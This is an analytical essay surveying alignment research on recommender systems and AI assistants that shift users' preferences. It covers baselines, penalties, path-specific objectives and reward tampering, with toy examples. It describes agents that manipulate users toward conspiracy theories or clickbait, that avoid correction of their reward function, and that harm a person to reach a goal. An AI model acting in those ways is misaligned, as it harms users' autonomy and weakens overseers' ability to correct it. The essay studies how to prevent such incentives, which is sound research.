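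The first factor is the share of the slate made up of that kind of item. $\beta$ controls how reliably the user picks what she likes, and it depends on where she is on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. If the slate represents the whole catalogue evenly, this formula gives an average engagement per step of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°, out of a maximum of 1. A recommender that maximizes engagement therefore has an incentive to move everyone to 270°, where their choices are more predictable.

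At each step, users also shift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. They expect future slates to resemble the last one, so a feed full of one kind of content draws them towards that content. The peaks in $\beta$ act as attractors. With the random recommender, users mostly drifted from 130° towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction, drove them to the opposite attractor.

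Preferences also drifted under the random-feed baseline, toward an attractor that Carroll and colleagues had built into the simulation. Curmei and colleagues object that the paper bases its simulated users on an economic theory of "chosen preferences" without discussing whether that theory describes people who use recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real users, and that they chose a setup in which the incentive to manipulate would be visible.

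Their method also has to work when nobody knows how preferences change. They generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train a model that predicts a user's next choice from her earlier slates and choices. The model infers the preferences behind those choices using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To find the random-feed baseline for a particular user, the model first infers what she probably wanted at the start, then predicts what she would have wanted after seeing random slates. The training data made this easier than it would be in practice, because about 40% of the steps showed users the slate that the random recommender would have offered. A platform that has always ranked its content would have little such data.

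### Results with perfect knowledge of the users

For the main results, the researchers trained each recommender directly on the simulated users and scored it with full knowledge of how those users change, without using the learned model. They call this "oracle" training and evaluation. A myopic recommender considers only the next step. The table gives totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. The two distances can be calculated from the first three rows.

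| Value of the chosen items | Unpenalised, myopic | Unpenalised, long-horizon | Penalised, myopic | Penalised, long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| Distance from starting preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
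| Distance from random-feed preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by giving people things whose value to them was slightly negative by either baseline. The penalty raised that value substantially but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the unpenalised myopic recommender's 5.71. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, which understates it.

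The penalised recommender's sum of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that recommender was trained to maximise the sum. Scoring higher than a recommender trained only on the first row shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the sum measures anything worth having. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders doesn't have this problem, since neither was trained on the baseline terms. The sum is lower for long-horizon training (6.33) than for myopic training (9.69), which agrees with the researchers' reading of the preference plots as showing a more worrying shift under long-horizon training.

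The result does not require equal weights. If each baseline term had $w$ times the weight of engagement, the penalised long-horizon recommender would beat the unpenalised one whenever $w$ exceeded about 0.19. A reader will therefore prefer the penalised recommender unless they give the baselines little or no weight, for example because they care only about current satisfaction.

The distance in the last column is negative because the items people picked were worth more under their initial preferences than under their later ones. An ordinary distance can't fall below zero, so a recommender would gain nothing by going past the baseline. Because this one can, it rewards the recommender for continuing to serve a user's initial preferences after they have changed.

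When both recommenders were trained on simulated choices from the learned model, the penalised one still scored higher in total with the true users (15.52 against 3.36). But the model underestimated how bad the worst policy was. For the unpenalised recommender in the table, it estimated a value of 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true value was −1.09, and a distance from the random-feed baseline of 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. It still ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, which is enough for deciding whether to use the penalty. But it reversed the order of the two penalised ones, whose true totals were close (16.05 and 15.52), and its errors were too large for setting a limit on influence.

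### What the hedge does when the baselines disagree

Carroll and colleagues combined two baselines because they trusted neither fully, and they describe the sum as "hedging our bets". Using starting preferences alone would encourage interference. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a related danger with AI assistants that pull users back towards a record of their past values while society changes around them. If the strength of the pull is fixed, users can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. Unlike that record, a baseline fixed on the first day doesn't even update as the user changes. The random-feed term reduces this problem by giving some credit for where the user would have drifted anyway. But as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024, scoring by natural shifts gives up on helping people do better than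 they would have done by themselves, and it can still reward influence.

The simulation did not test the value of hedging with two baselines, because both rank the four recommenders in the same order, from the penalised long-horizon one (best) to the unpenalised long-horizon one (worst). The rankings agree because users started at 130° on the circle and drifted naturally towards 80°, only 50° away, while the engagement peak at 270° was far from both.

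The two terms add up to $x^\top(u_0 + u^{\text{rnd}})$, so when the baselines differ, they act together like a single preference that points midway between them. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the length of this combined preference is $2\cos(\theta/2)$. At 50° apart, the length is 1.81 out of a possible 2, and the combined preference points to 105°, a taste that the user has under neither baseline. At 120° apart, the length is 1, so the two baselines together have no more weight than one would alone. At 180° apart, the length is zero, because any item the user picks gains as much value under one baseline as it loses under the other, and only engagement is left in the objective.

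The hedge therefore gives the least protection where the choice of baseline matters most. For example, a user might arrive strongly favouring one kind of political content, but would have come to favour its opposite with a random feed. Designers might reasonably disagree about which preference to respect. The equal-weight objective protects neither, and lets the recommender shift the user's preferences to wherever engagement is highest.

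Uncertainty weakens the random-feed term in a similar way. If a user could have developed any of several different preferences under a random feed, the average of those preferences is a shorter vector, so the starting preferences dominate the sum. The two baselines therefore have unequal influence, and the imbalance is largest for users whose preferences under a random feed are most uncertain.

### Trying it outside the simulation

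Later work kept the idea of penalising departures from a reference policy, though not always a random one. Kanwal and Tran base the reference on the person's culture and stage of development. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2022 paper but instead penalises the chance that a user will choose harmful content, which requires a list of harmful items but no baseline for preferences. Its recommender never shows those items, but it can still change users' tastes in ways that make them more likely to look for the items elsewhere. The experiments start from real film ratings but again simulate the users' reactions.

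Nobody seems to have tested the penalised objective on real users. Live experiments with recommenders have tested other things. At the retailer Wayfair, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), 95% of customers saw the company's recommender and a control group of 5% saw recommendations based on popularity. The experiment measured searches, clicks and purchases. The control was a default that a shop might actually use, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would have compared with people who saw random products.

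The simulated users must pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing, and Chee and colleagues' users can turn down the recommendations and find something for themselves. If the random baseline were run on real people, many would presumably do the same or leave. Those who stayed would be unusual, and for those who left, the experiment would measure how preferences change without a feed.

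A milder kind of randomness might keep users from leaving. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a preregistered experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. For each user, the researchers randomised among films in blocks, using the site's estimate of how much that user would like each one. People might use a random feed for a year if it were restricted to films they would probably enjoy. But the old recommender's estimates of each user's tastes would then determine what the feed could contain, and so would be part of the baseline.

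## Path-specific objectives: filling in preferences from a default policy

Penalizing distance from the baseline gives an AI an incentive to control where its users' preferences end up, because its score rises as they approach the baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove this incentive. Their recommender is scored on the clicks its items would have received if the user's preferences had developed under a default policy, so it can't raise its score by changing the user's real preferences or by holding them in place.

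### Delicate state

The method first divides the state of the AI's environment into a delicate part and a robust part. Part of the state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. There may be no defensible ranking of beliefs for a designer to turn into a reward, or nobody may trust the designer to write one.

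Subtlety can have other causes. The law may forbid an AI to move a share price on purpose, even if the designer could specify the right price. And a reward can't protect the program that calculates it if the AI can rewrite that program. The robust part is everything the designer is happy to reward directly, such as the bandwidth that a video feed uses.

### From a diagram to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what in a decision, to find out whether an AI can gain by influencing the delicate part. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives one for a recommender. A square stands for the choice of posts, a diamond for the clicks that the AI maximises, and circles for everything else, including the user's opinions. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what interests them. Another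 path runs from the posts to the clicks through the user's later opinions.

The second route makes possible an instrumental control incentive, where influencing opinions is a way to raise the score. To test for one, suppose the AI could choose one post for its effect on opinions and a different post for all its other effects. If this would change the expected score under every optimal policy, the incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows the incentive exactly when some route of arrows leads from the decision through the opinions to the score. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a route, but finding a route doesn't establish that the incentive exists or how strong it is.

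Nobody can cut this route in the real world, because posts do affect opinions. A path-specific objective cuts it in the model that calculates the score. For each candidate action $a$, the AI maximises

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken if the AI had chosen a default action $\bar a$. Everything else in the model follows from the action $a$. The score thus combines the posts the AI is considering with a user who has seen the default posts.

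A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example. A feed shows up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as they don't click on one. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.97. If we fill in the user's original opinion of pandas, every panda post has a 40% chance of a click, the expected total falls to 0.66, and the feed shows cats.

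### No gain from influence, but influence all the same

Now suppose the first panda post gets a click 60% of the time. With the original opinion filled in, five panda posts are worth 1.38 clicks, so the feed shows them and some users become enthusiasts. Their conversion adds nothing to the score and is a side effect of showing people what they already preferred.

A strong enough penalty on distance from starting preferences would keep this feed away from pandas, but it would also encourage the feed to interfere when users' preferences change for other reasons. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

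The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 is close to a path-specific objective if one baseline gets all the weight. But the user's real preferences still determine which items she picks, so a recommender trained with the penalty can still gain by influencing them. A path-specific objective also replaces her real choices with the ones she would make if her preferences had developed under the default policy.

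Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. By this definition, the panda feed doesn't intentionally create enthusiasts. The lack of intent may matter for blame, but it doesn't change what the users end up wanting.

### Three ways to fill in the preferences

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the filled-in state $\bar z$ after $n$ more steps. In the formulas, $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the robust and delicate parts of the present state, and $\sim$ means "drawn from".

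| Method | Filled-in preferences | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trustworthy default policy $\bar\pi$, and a model of how preferences respond to it |
| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how preferences usually change |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the person's preferences, and grounds to expect little change |

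They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as fallbacks when nobody can simulate the whole system. For the reader from the first section, a policy baseline would be a year with the chronological or the random feed, a state baseline would be an assumed growth of ten points a year, and a fixed state would be her starting interest. The choice again determines whether the AI should show her the long article or the clip.

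The filled-in value must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. Suppose a feed scored this morning's posts by what users said they liked this evening. The posts would affect those answers, so the feed could again score better by changing users' preferences. This dependence can be harder to spot if the preferences come from a model trained on ordinary click histories, because those clicks already include the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time. But according to another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, learning from only one post per user would leave much less data and might make the recommendations much worse.

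The estimate can be inaccurate without bringing the incentive back, as long as it's independent of the action. This helps because, beyond a single step, no experiment can determine the true path-specific effect without further assumptions. The calculation requires knowing how the same user would have developed under both the candidate action and the default, and outside a simulation she can only live through one of them. If the estimate is wrong, the AI still has nothing to gain from changing her preferences, but it may show her things that suit somebody else.

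The formulas also start from the present state, so like the stepwise baseline they take earlier influence as given. The paper is inconsistent about this for the fixed state, because its formula uses the present preferences $z_t$ but its description and recommendation experiment use the preferences at the start. If the AI has already moved a reader from 40 to 55, using present preferences would fill in 55, while using starting preferences would fill in 40.

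### Barging for ice cream

A small example in the paper illustrates the objective. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always gets the agent there, but so late that the reward is only 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. Trying the short path while the person is there achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the path.

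An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. With a penalty of 11 for barging, the same behaviour would have earned −1. The example aims to get good behaviour without that penalty, since nobody knows how to set it for a truly delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and fill it in as "on the path", whatever the agent does. The short way is then worth 0 even after barging, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

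The agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short route. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 including the penalty for barging.

This flexibility depends on updating the filled-in position after each move. If the starting position were used throughout, the short way would always look worthless, even with nobody on it. Updating is sensible for a path but harder to accept for preferences. If a feed accidentally turned Bob, the imaginary user from the first section, into a conspiracy theorist, it would then serve him conspiracy theories, because his current preferences would favour them.

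### When the default policy barges too

Farquhar and colleagues ask for a trustworthy default policy but didn't test an untrustworthy one. The payoffs are simple enough to work out what one would do. If the default policy barges on its first move, the filled-in position is "on the path" for the first move, because nothing has happened yet, and "in the river" from the second move on.

| Plan | Actual reward | Score if the default never barges | Score if the default barges |
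|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Try the short way twice | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the barging default, the long path has the lowest score. The other two plans tie at 10, so the agent gains nothing from barging, as the theory predicts, but it also has no reason to avoid it. Depending on how it breaks the tie, it either pushes the person into the river or keeps walking up to someone who has moved out of the way only in the hypothetical future where the agent follows the default policy.

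The same thing can happen with preferences. The system is penalised for pushing conspiracy theories while Bob hates them, and rewarded for it once he is converted. Suppose the default policy is an old engagement-maximising feed that pushes them from the first step, and the designer simulates it once, from the beginning. The simulated Bob is a convert from the second step on. Because the path-specific objective scores the system by the simulated Bob's preferences, the system does best to wait one step and then push conspiracy theories at the real Bob, who still hates them. This converts him, although the system had nothing to gain from his conversion.

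Filling in Bob's starting preferences would have prevented this, since every push would then be penalised. A trustworthy default policy would also have prevented it, but before applying the mathematics, someone has to decide which policies are trustworthy, and that means judging which influences on Bob are acceptable.

### The recommendation simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose which type of article to show, and a click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. By assumption, all users become more interested in whatever they see.

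A network in this service learns to predict clicks one step at a time, so it doesn't learn directly from its effects on later clicks. The incentive to change users comes from a second layer of training, which copies the most successful networks over the least successful every ten steps. This favours networks whose earlier recommendations happened to make users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this layer made users' interests drift faster and further, even though the measure of success stayed the same.

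Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They did not change the step-by-step learning, and used filled-in interests only when deciding which networks to copy. The policy baseline came from a default policy that picks articles uniformly at random, much like the random feed in the previous section. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly stronger at every step. The fixed state was the users' initial interests.

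Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions left users' interests closer to where they began than ordinary training did. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None noticeably reduced recommendation accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to training time.

The three versions probably gave similar results because each fills in interests that the networks can't affect, which removes the incentive to make users predictable. The choice of baseline couldn't remove the remaining drift, because users grow fonder of whatever they see and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same favourites. Even a random policy caused some drift. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing the incentive reduces drift in this simulated world, but weak evidence about which baseline to use.

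The effect of a path-specific objective depends heavily on what the designer calls delicate, as the example of user loyalty shows. In this simulation, ordinary training gradually fills the service with predictable users. Farquhar and colleagues intended the path-specific objective to leave that process alone, and it did. They thought it acceptable for a service to build loyalty by serving people well. A designer who worried about a news service losing all its readers with unusual tastes would have treated loyalty as delicate too.

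### Stability

Because some drift remains, removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but which someone could fumble with at random, or even use as a mallet, without opening.

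They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people keep them despite influences from many directions. But they also describe a possible exception, in which the content that most interests someone with a particular worldview might also radicalise them. A feed designed only to interest that person would then radicalise them without any incentive to do so. One example like this is enough to show that a system is unstable, but showing that a system is stable is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

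The assumption looks doubtful for recommender systems. If mere exposure works on real users as Curmei and colleagues modelled it, any feed that repeats itself will shift users' tastes toward whatever it repeats. We can't use the simulation to estimate how strong this effect is in real users, because its designers built the effect into it.

Armstrong and Gorman illustrate a related problem with an AI that chooses opponents for a new player of a mobile game, aiming to sell him items. The shop offers a longsword and a much flashier, more expensive sword that is no better in play. If the player loses to someone with the flashy sword, he will overrate it and buy it. The designers therefore fill in his original ranking of the items. Either opponent would teach him that swords are useful, and with his original ranking he would buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so the AI has no reason to prefer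 the opponent with the flashy sword.

This works as long as the player's ranking of the items and his knowledge of the game change independently. But suppose that learning to play with the flashy sword also makes him overrate it. The designers filled in his ranking but not his knowledge, so the AI can still benefit from what he learns, and his ranking changes along with his knowledge. Armstrong and Gorman warn that an AI can then learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. The researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that an AI can influence something without having an incentive to, and had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make that distinction.

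A feed has the same problem if its designers protect users' political views but not their beliefs about crime or immigration. The feed can still gain by changing those beliefs, which may in turn change users' political views.

### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Several earlier designs are path-specific objectives with different defaults. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of them need the delicate state to be stable, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

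The simplest option is the frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives*. The designers train a model of the user's preferences, stop updating it, and reward the AI for the clicks the model predicts. In the terms used here, this is a fixed state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same idea for an AI's reward function, which is the rule that turns outcomes into reward. At each moment the AI judges the future by its present reward function, even if someone may change that function later.

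They found that this can lead to interference. In their gridworld, the reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, and walking past the user corrects it. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because its current reward function places no value on collecting diamonds. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. If a feed with a fixed state that it updates every day took into account that tomorrow's feed will serve tomorrow's preferences, it might therefore try to keep its users as they are.

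Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline instead. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, which the designers choose because it has little effect on the user. A drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. If the method were applied to preferences, the agent could likewise ignore a change of mind that happened because it showed the user a good argument.

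Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use an envelope to illustrate a general version. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by writing if it is instead told to maximise what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, because its own message is no evidence of what that would have been. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

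Their experiment shows how much can depend on the default policy. An agent learns which career to pursue by asking its parents, and money is worth 10 to a banker while a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. In one version, the mother would say banker and the father doctor, so an ordinary agent can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is already set to banker and it goes straight to the money. It can't influence its goal, but only because the researchers fixed that goal when they chose the default. If the default had been to walk to the father, the right career would have been doctor.

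Krueger and colleagues' method, context swapping, needs no explicit model of preferences. It trains many systems in parallel and moves each one to a different group of users at every step, so a system that makes its users more predictable leaves the benefit to its successor. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news service. Farquhar and colleagues explain that each system eventually returns to the same users, so swapping weakens the incentive to make them more predictable but doesn't remove it, and that the groups diverge in the meantime. In their own runs, swapping reduced drift at first and increased it later. The baseline for context swapping is users whom other copies of the same AI have already influenced.

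An older proposal makes the AI's own behaviour the default. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's with the rule

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}_{\,A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'),\, do(B))}\,[U(C)]$$

Here $B$ is the thing the AI should not use as a means, such as the user's preferences, and $C$ is the outcome. The AI's usual behaviour $d$ determines $B$, and the behaviour under evaluation $d'$ determines everything else. $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ does better against the $B$ that $d$ produces. Sometimes only a random mixture of behaviours is optimal. In Taylor's example, if the AI makes ten paperclips, people press a shutdown button, and it would have scored better by shutting down at once. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it would have scored better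 by making paperclips. The optimal behaviour is to do each half the time.

Under this rule, the AI gains nothing by changing $B$, but the baseline already includes all of the AI's influence. A feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then showed him conspiracy theories would pass the test, because no other content would better satisfy the preferences it gave him.

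## Models of changing preferences: the do-nothing policy as the baseline

A path-specific objective gives an AI no incentive to change people's preferences, but the AI may still change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence to include these side effects, and they compare each AI with a do-nothing policy. In their proposals, this baseline can supply the preferences for scoring the AI's actions, limit how the AI may change people, or set a minimum standard for its results.

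### A decision process in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI's actions move the world from state to state and a fixed reward function scores each step. The dynamic-reward version adds a variable $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind, and the AI's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s_t$ and the person:

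$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same step can be worth −100 to the person at one time and 100 at another. The model doesn't specify which of these values counts, so a designer decides by choosing an objective.

The variable $\theta$ covers anything that affects how someone judges the AI's actions, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues made it this broad because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably distinguish a taste from hunger or a false belief. But this breadth makes the baseline harder to use. If a chatbot tells a patient that grapefruit interferes with her medicine and she stops wanting grapefruit, her reward function changes in any model that includes beliefs in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count, but they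 leave the decision to whoever builds the model.

Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the course of the person's states of mind over $H$ steps, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the do-nothing policy. The definitions are then:

- Natural reward evolution, their version of natural preference evolution, is the probability distribution $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$.
- A policy $\pi$ influences the person if $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$.
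- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Under this definition, a policy either influences people or doesn't, so one that makes them very slightly fonder of cats counts just as much as one that turns them into conspiracy theorists. The definition can also miss influence because it compares only probabilities. In the earlier example, a reader's interest in long articles depends on whether a friend lends her a magazine, with an even chance of each result. An AI could toss a coin and push her interest to one level or the other, whatever her friend did. The probabilities would match those under the do-nothing policy, so by this definition the AI would not have influenced her.

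The definition of an influence incentive is broader than Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the AI can gain by changing the person. The panda feed from the previous section gains nothing by creating enthusiasts, but it has an influence incentive if doing nothing would have produced fewer of them. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because ruling out the narrower incentive is reassuring only where unintended changes are mostly harmless, which they doubt is true of many real settings.

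### Evaluator, constraint and floor

The rival to all three uses of the do-nothing policy is initial reward, which scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. If $r_t(\theta)$ is the score that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$, the AI looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_0) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_0)\big]$$

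Natural-shifts reward replaces those fixed preferences with the ones the person would have had without the AI. The do-nothing policy acts as an evaluator:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)\Big]$$

At each step, the formula scores the AI's actual action by every state of mind the person might have been in by then had the AI done nothing, and weights each score by that state's probability. In their 2022 work on recommender systems, the same group had approximated this natural course with a random feed.

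Constrained real-time reward uses the do-nothing policy as a constraint. The AI satisfies the person's actual preferences at each moment, but it may choose only among policies that leave the natural course of those preferences intact:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

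The do-nothing policy can also serve as a floor. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy is expected to earn if the reward function $R_\theta$ scores the whole period. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Carroll and colleagues require a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by the reward function of every reachable state of mind, meaning every one that some policy could produce. The do-nothing policy always meets this condition, so they add a second one, Pareto efficiency, which means that no other policy meeting the first condition is at least as good by all of these reward functions and better by at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

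The do-nothing policy supplies only the results that the AI has to match. Every version of the person that any policy could bring about judges both those results and the AI's, so the floor doesn't depend on what the person would have wanted without the AI.

### When Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist

Bob, the imaginary user from the first section, originally hated conspiracy theories and would have gone on hating them without the AI, so judging by his starting preferences leads to the same verdict as judging by his natural preferences. The verdicts can differ if he already believes the theories when the AI arrives but would give them up if left alone.

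At each step the AI can influence Bob, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Influence is worth 100 to Bob the theorist and −100 to natural Bob. To keep the arithmetic simple, let doing nothing be worth 0 to both. Over four steps, the scores are:

| What the AI does | Score by starting preferences | Score by natural preferences |
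|---|---|---|
| Influences Bob at every step | 400 | −200 |
| Influences him once, then stops | 100 | 100 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Under initial reward, the AI should keep Bob a theorist forever. Under natural-shifts reward, it should influence him once and then stop, because without the AI he would have been a theorist only at the first step. That influence keeps him a theorist for one step longer than he would have been otherwise. The delay doesn't lower the AI's score, because from the second step on, the score is based on the preferences Bob would have had without the AI, and by then he would have recovered.

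The constraint and the floor are stricter, and both require the AI to do nothing from the beginning. Even one push would break the constraint by changing the course of Bob's preferences, and it would break the floor because natural Bob would score it −100.

The paper's appendix gives the same result for initial reward, but its main table of optimal policies lists natural-shifts reward only for a Bob who starts in his natural state. Another table covers AIs that make a new plan at every step, and there an AI using natural-shifts reward keeps influencing a Bob who is already a theorist. The formula is the same, but the first push leaves Bob a theorist at the second step, and the new plan starts from that state. His natural course from there again begins with one step as a theorist, so the best plan again begins with a push, and the AI never reaches the part of any plan where it stops pushing.

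Natural-shifts reward therefore behaves like the inaction baseline if the AI plans once, and like the stepwise baseline if it keeps replanning. To get the first behaviour, a designer has to fix the date from which the AI is assumed to be absent. Periodically updating the preferences in initial reward has the same weakness because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a locked-in Bob might tell the designers again that he wants conspiracy theories.

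Maximising initial reward can lead to interference even when the person's starting preferences are harmless. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a robot helps a player who wants a high score but also enjoys particular jobs, and who comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Suppose that at first she enjoys only delivering plates. A robot that maximises her starting preferences has a reason to stop her putting onions in a pot, even when that would raise the score, because she might come to enjoy it and deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises her preferences at each moment has a reason to stop her delivering plates until she comes to enjoy adding onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate.

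There is still a case for using starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If her resolve would have weakened even without the assistant, her natural preferences favour placing the order, while her starting preferences favour refusing. But she gave the original instruction for exactly this situation.

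### The reluctant poet

The poet example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that scoring by natural preferences can still reward influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never starts and keeps the ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then hate being a poet, and each further step as one would be worth −10 to him.

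Without the AI, Derek would have kept wanting to write poetry, so natural-shifts reward uses that preference to score every step. The best policy under this reward is to make him a poet and keep him one. Initial reward gives the same result because it also scores every step by that preference. The AI gets no reward for changing Derek's preferences, but it does get reward for making him a poet, and becoming a poet changes his preferences.

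The constraint protects Derek because becoming a poet would alter the course of his preferences, and the floor protects him because the unhappy Derek the policy would create judges the policy worse than doing nothing.

Whether Derek needs protection is debatable. Carroll and colleagues mark the pro-poetry policy as undesirable but say such labels are value judgments. Derek knew that poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, and a friend who helped him might be respecting his ambition. The example is stronger evidence about the formula than about Derek. A person's natural preferences can favour a policy that leaves the real person miserable, and the score does not include that misery.

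A clickbait example shows the same flaw and is harder to dispute. A feed can show news or clickbait, and clickbait is more rewarding at first but leaves users disillusioned with the feed. The do-nothing action is to show news, which keeps users trusting. Natural-shifts reward therefore values each piece of clickbait as a trusting user would, even when the real user is disillusioned, so the best policy under this reward is to show clickbait every time.

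### What the floor permits

The floor rules out some bad policies that look good by the person's preferences at each moment. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the AI changes her. Afterwards, she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Scoring by her preferences at the time favours changing her, because the changed person gives both options higher scores. But the floor rules this out, because influence is worse than inaction under both reward functions.

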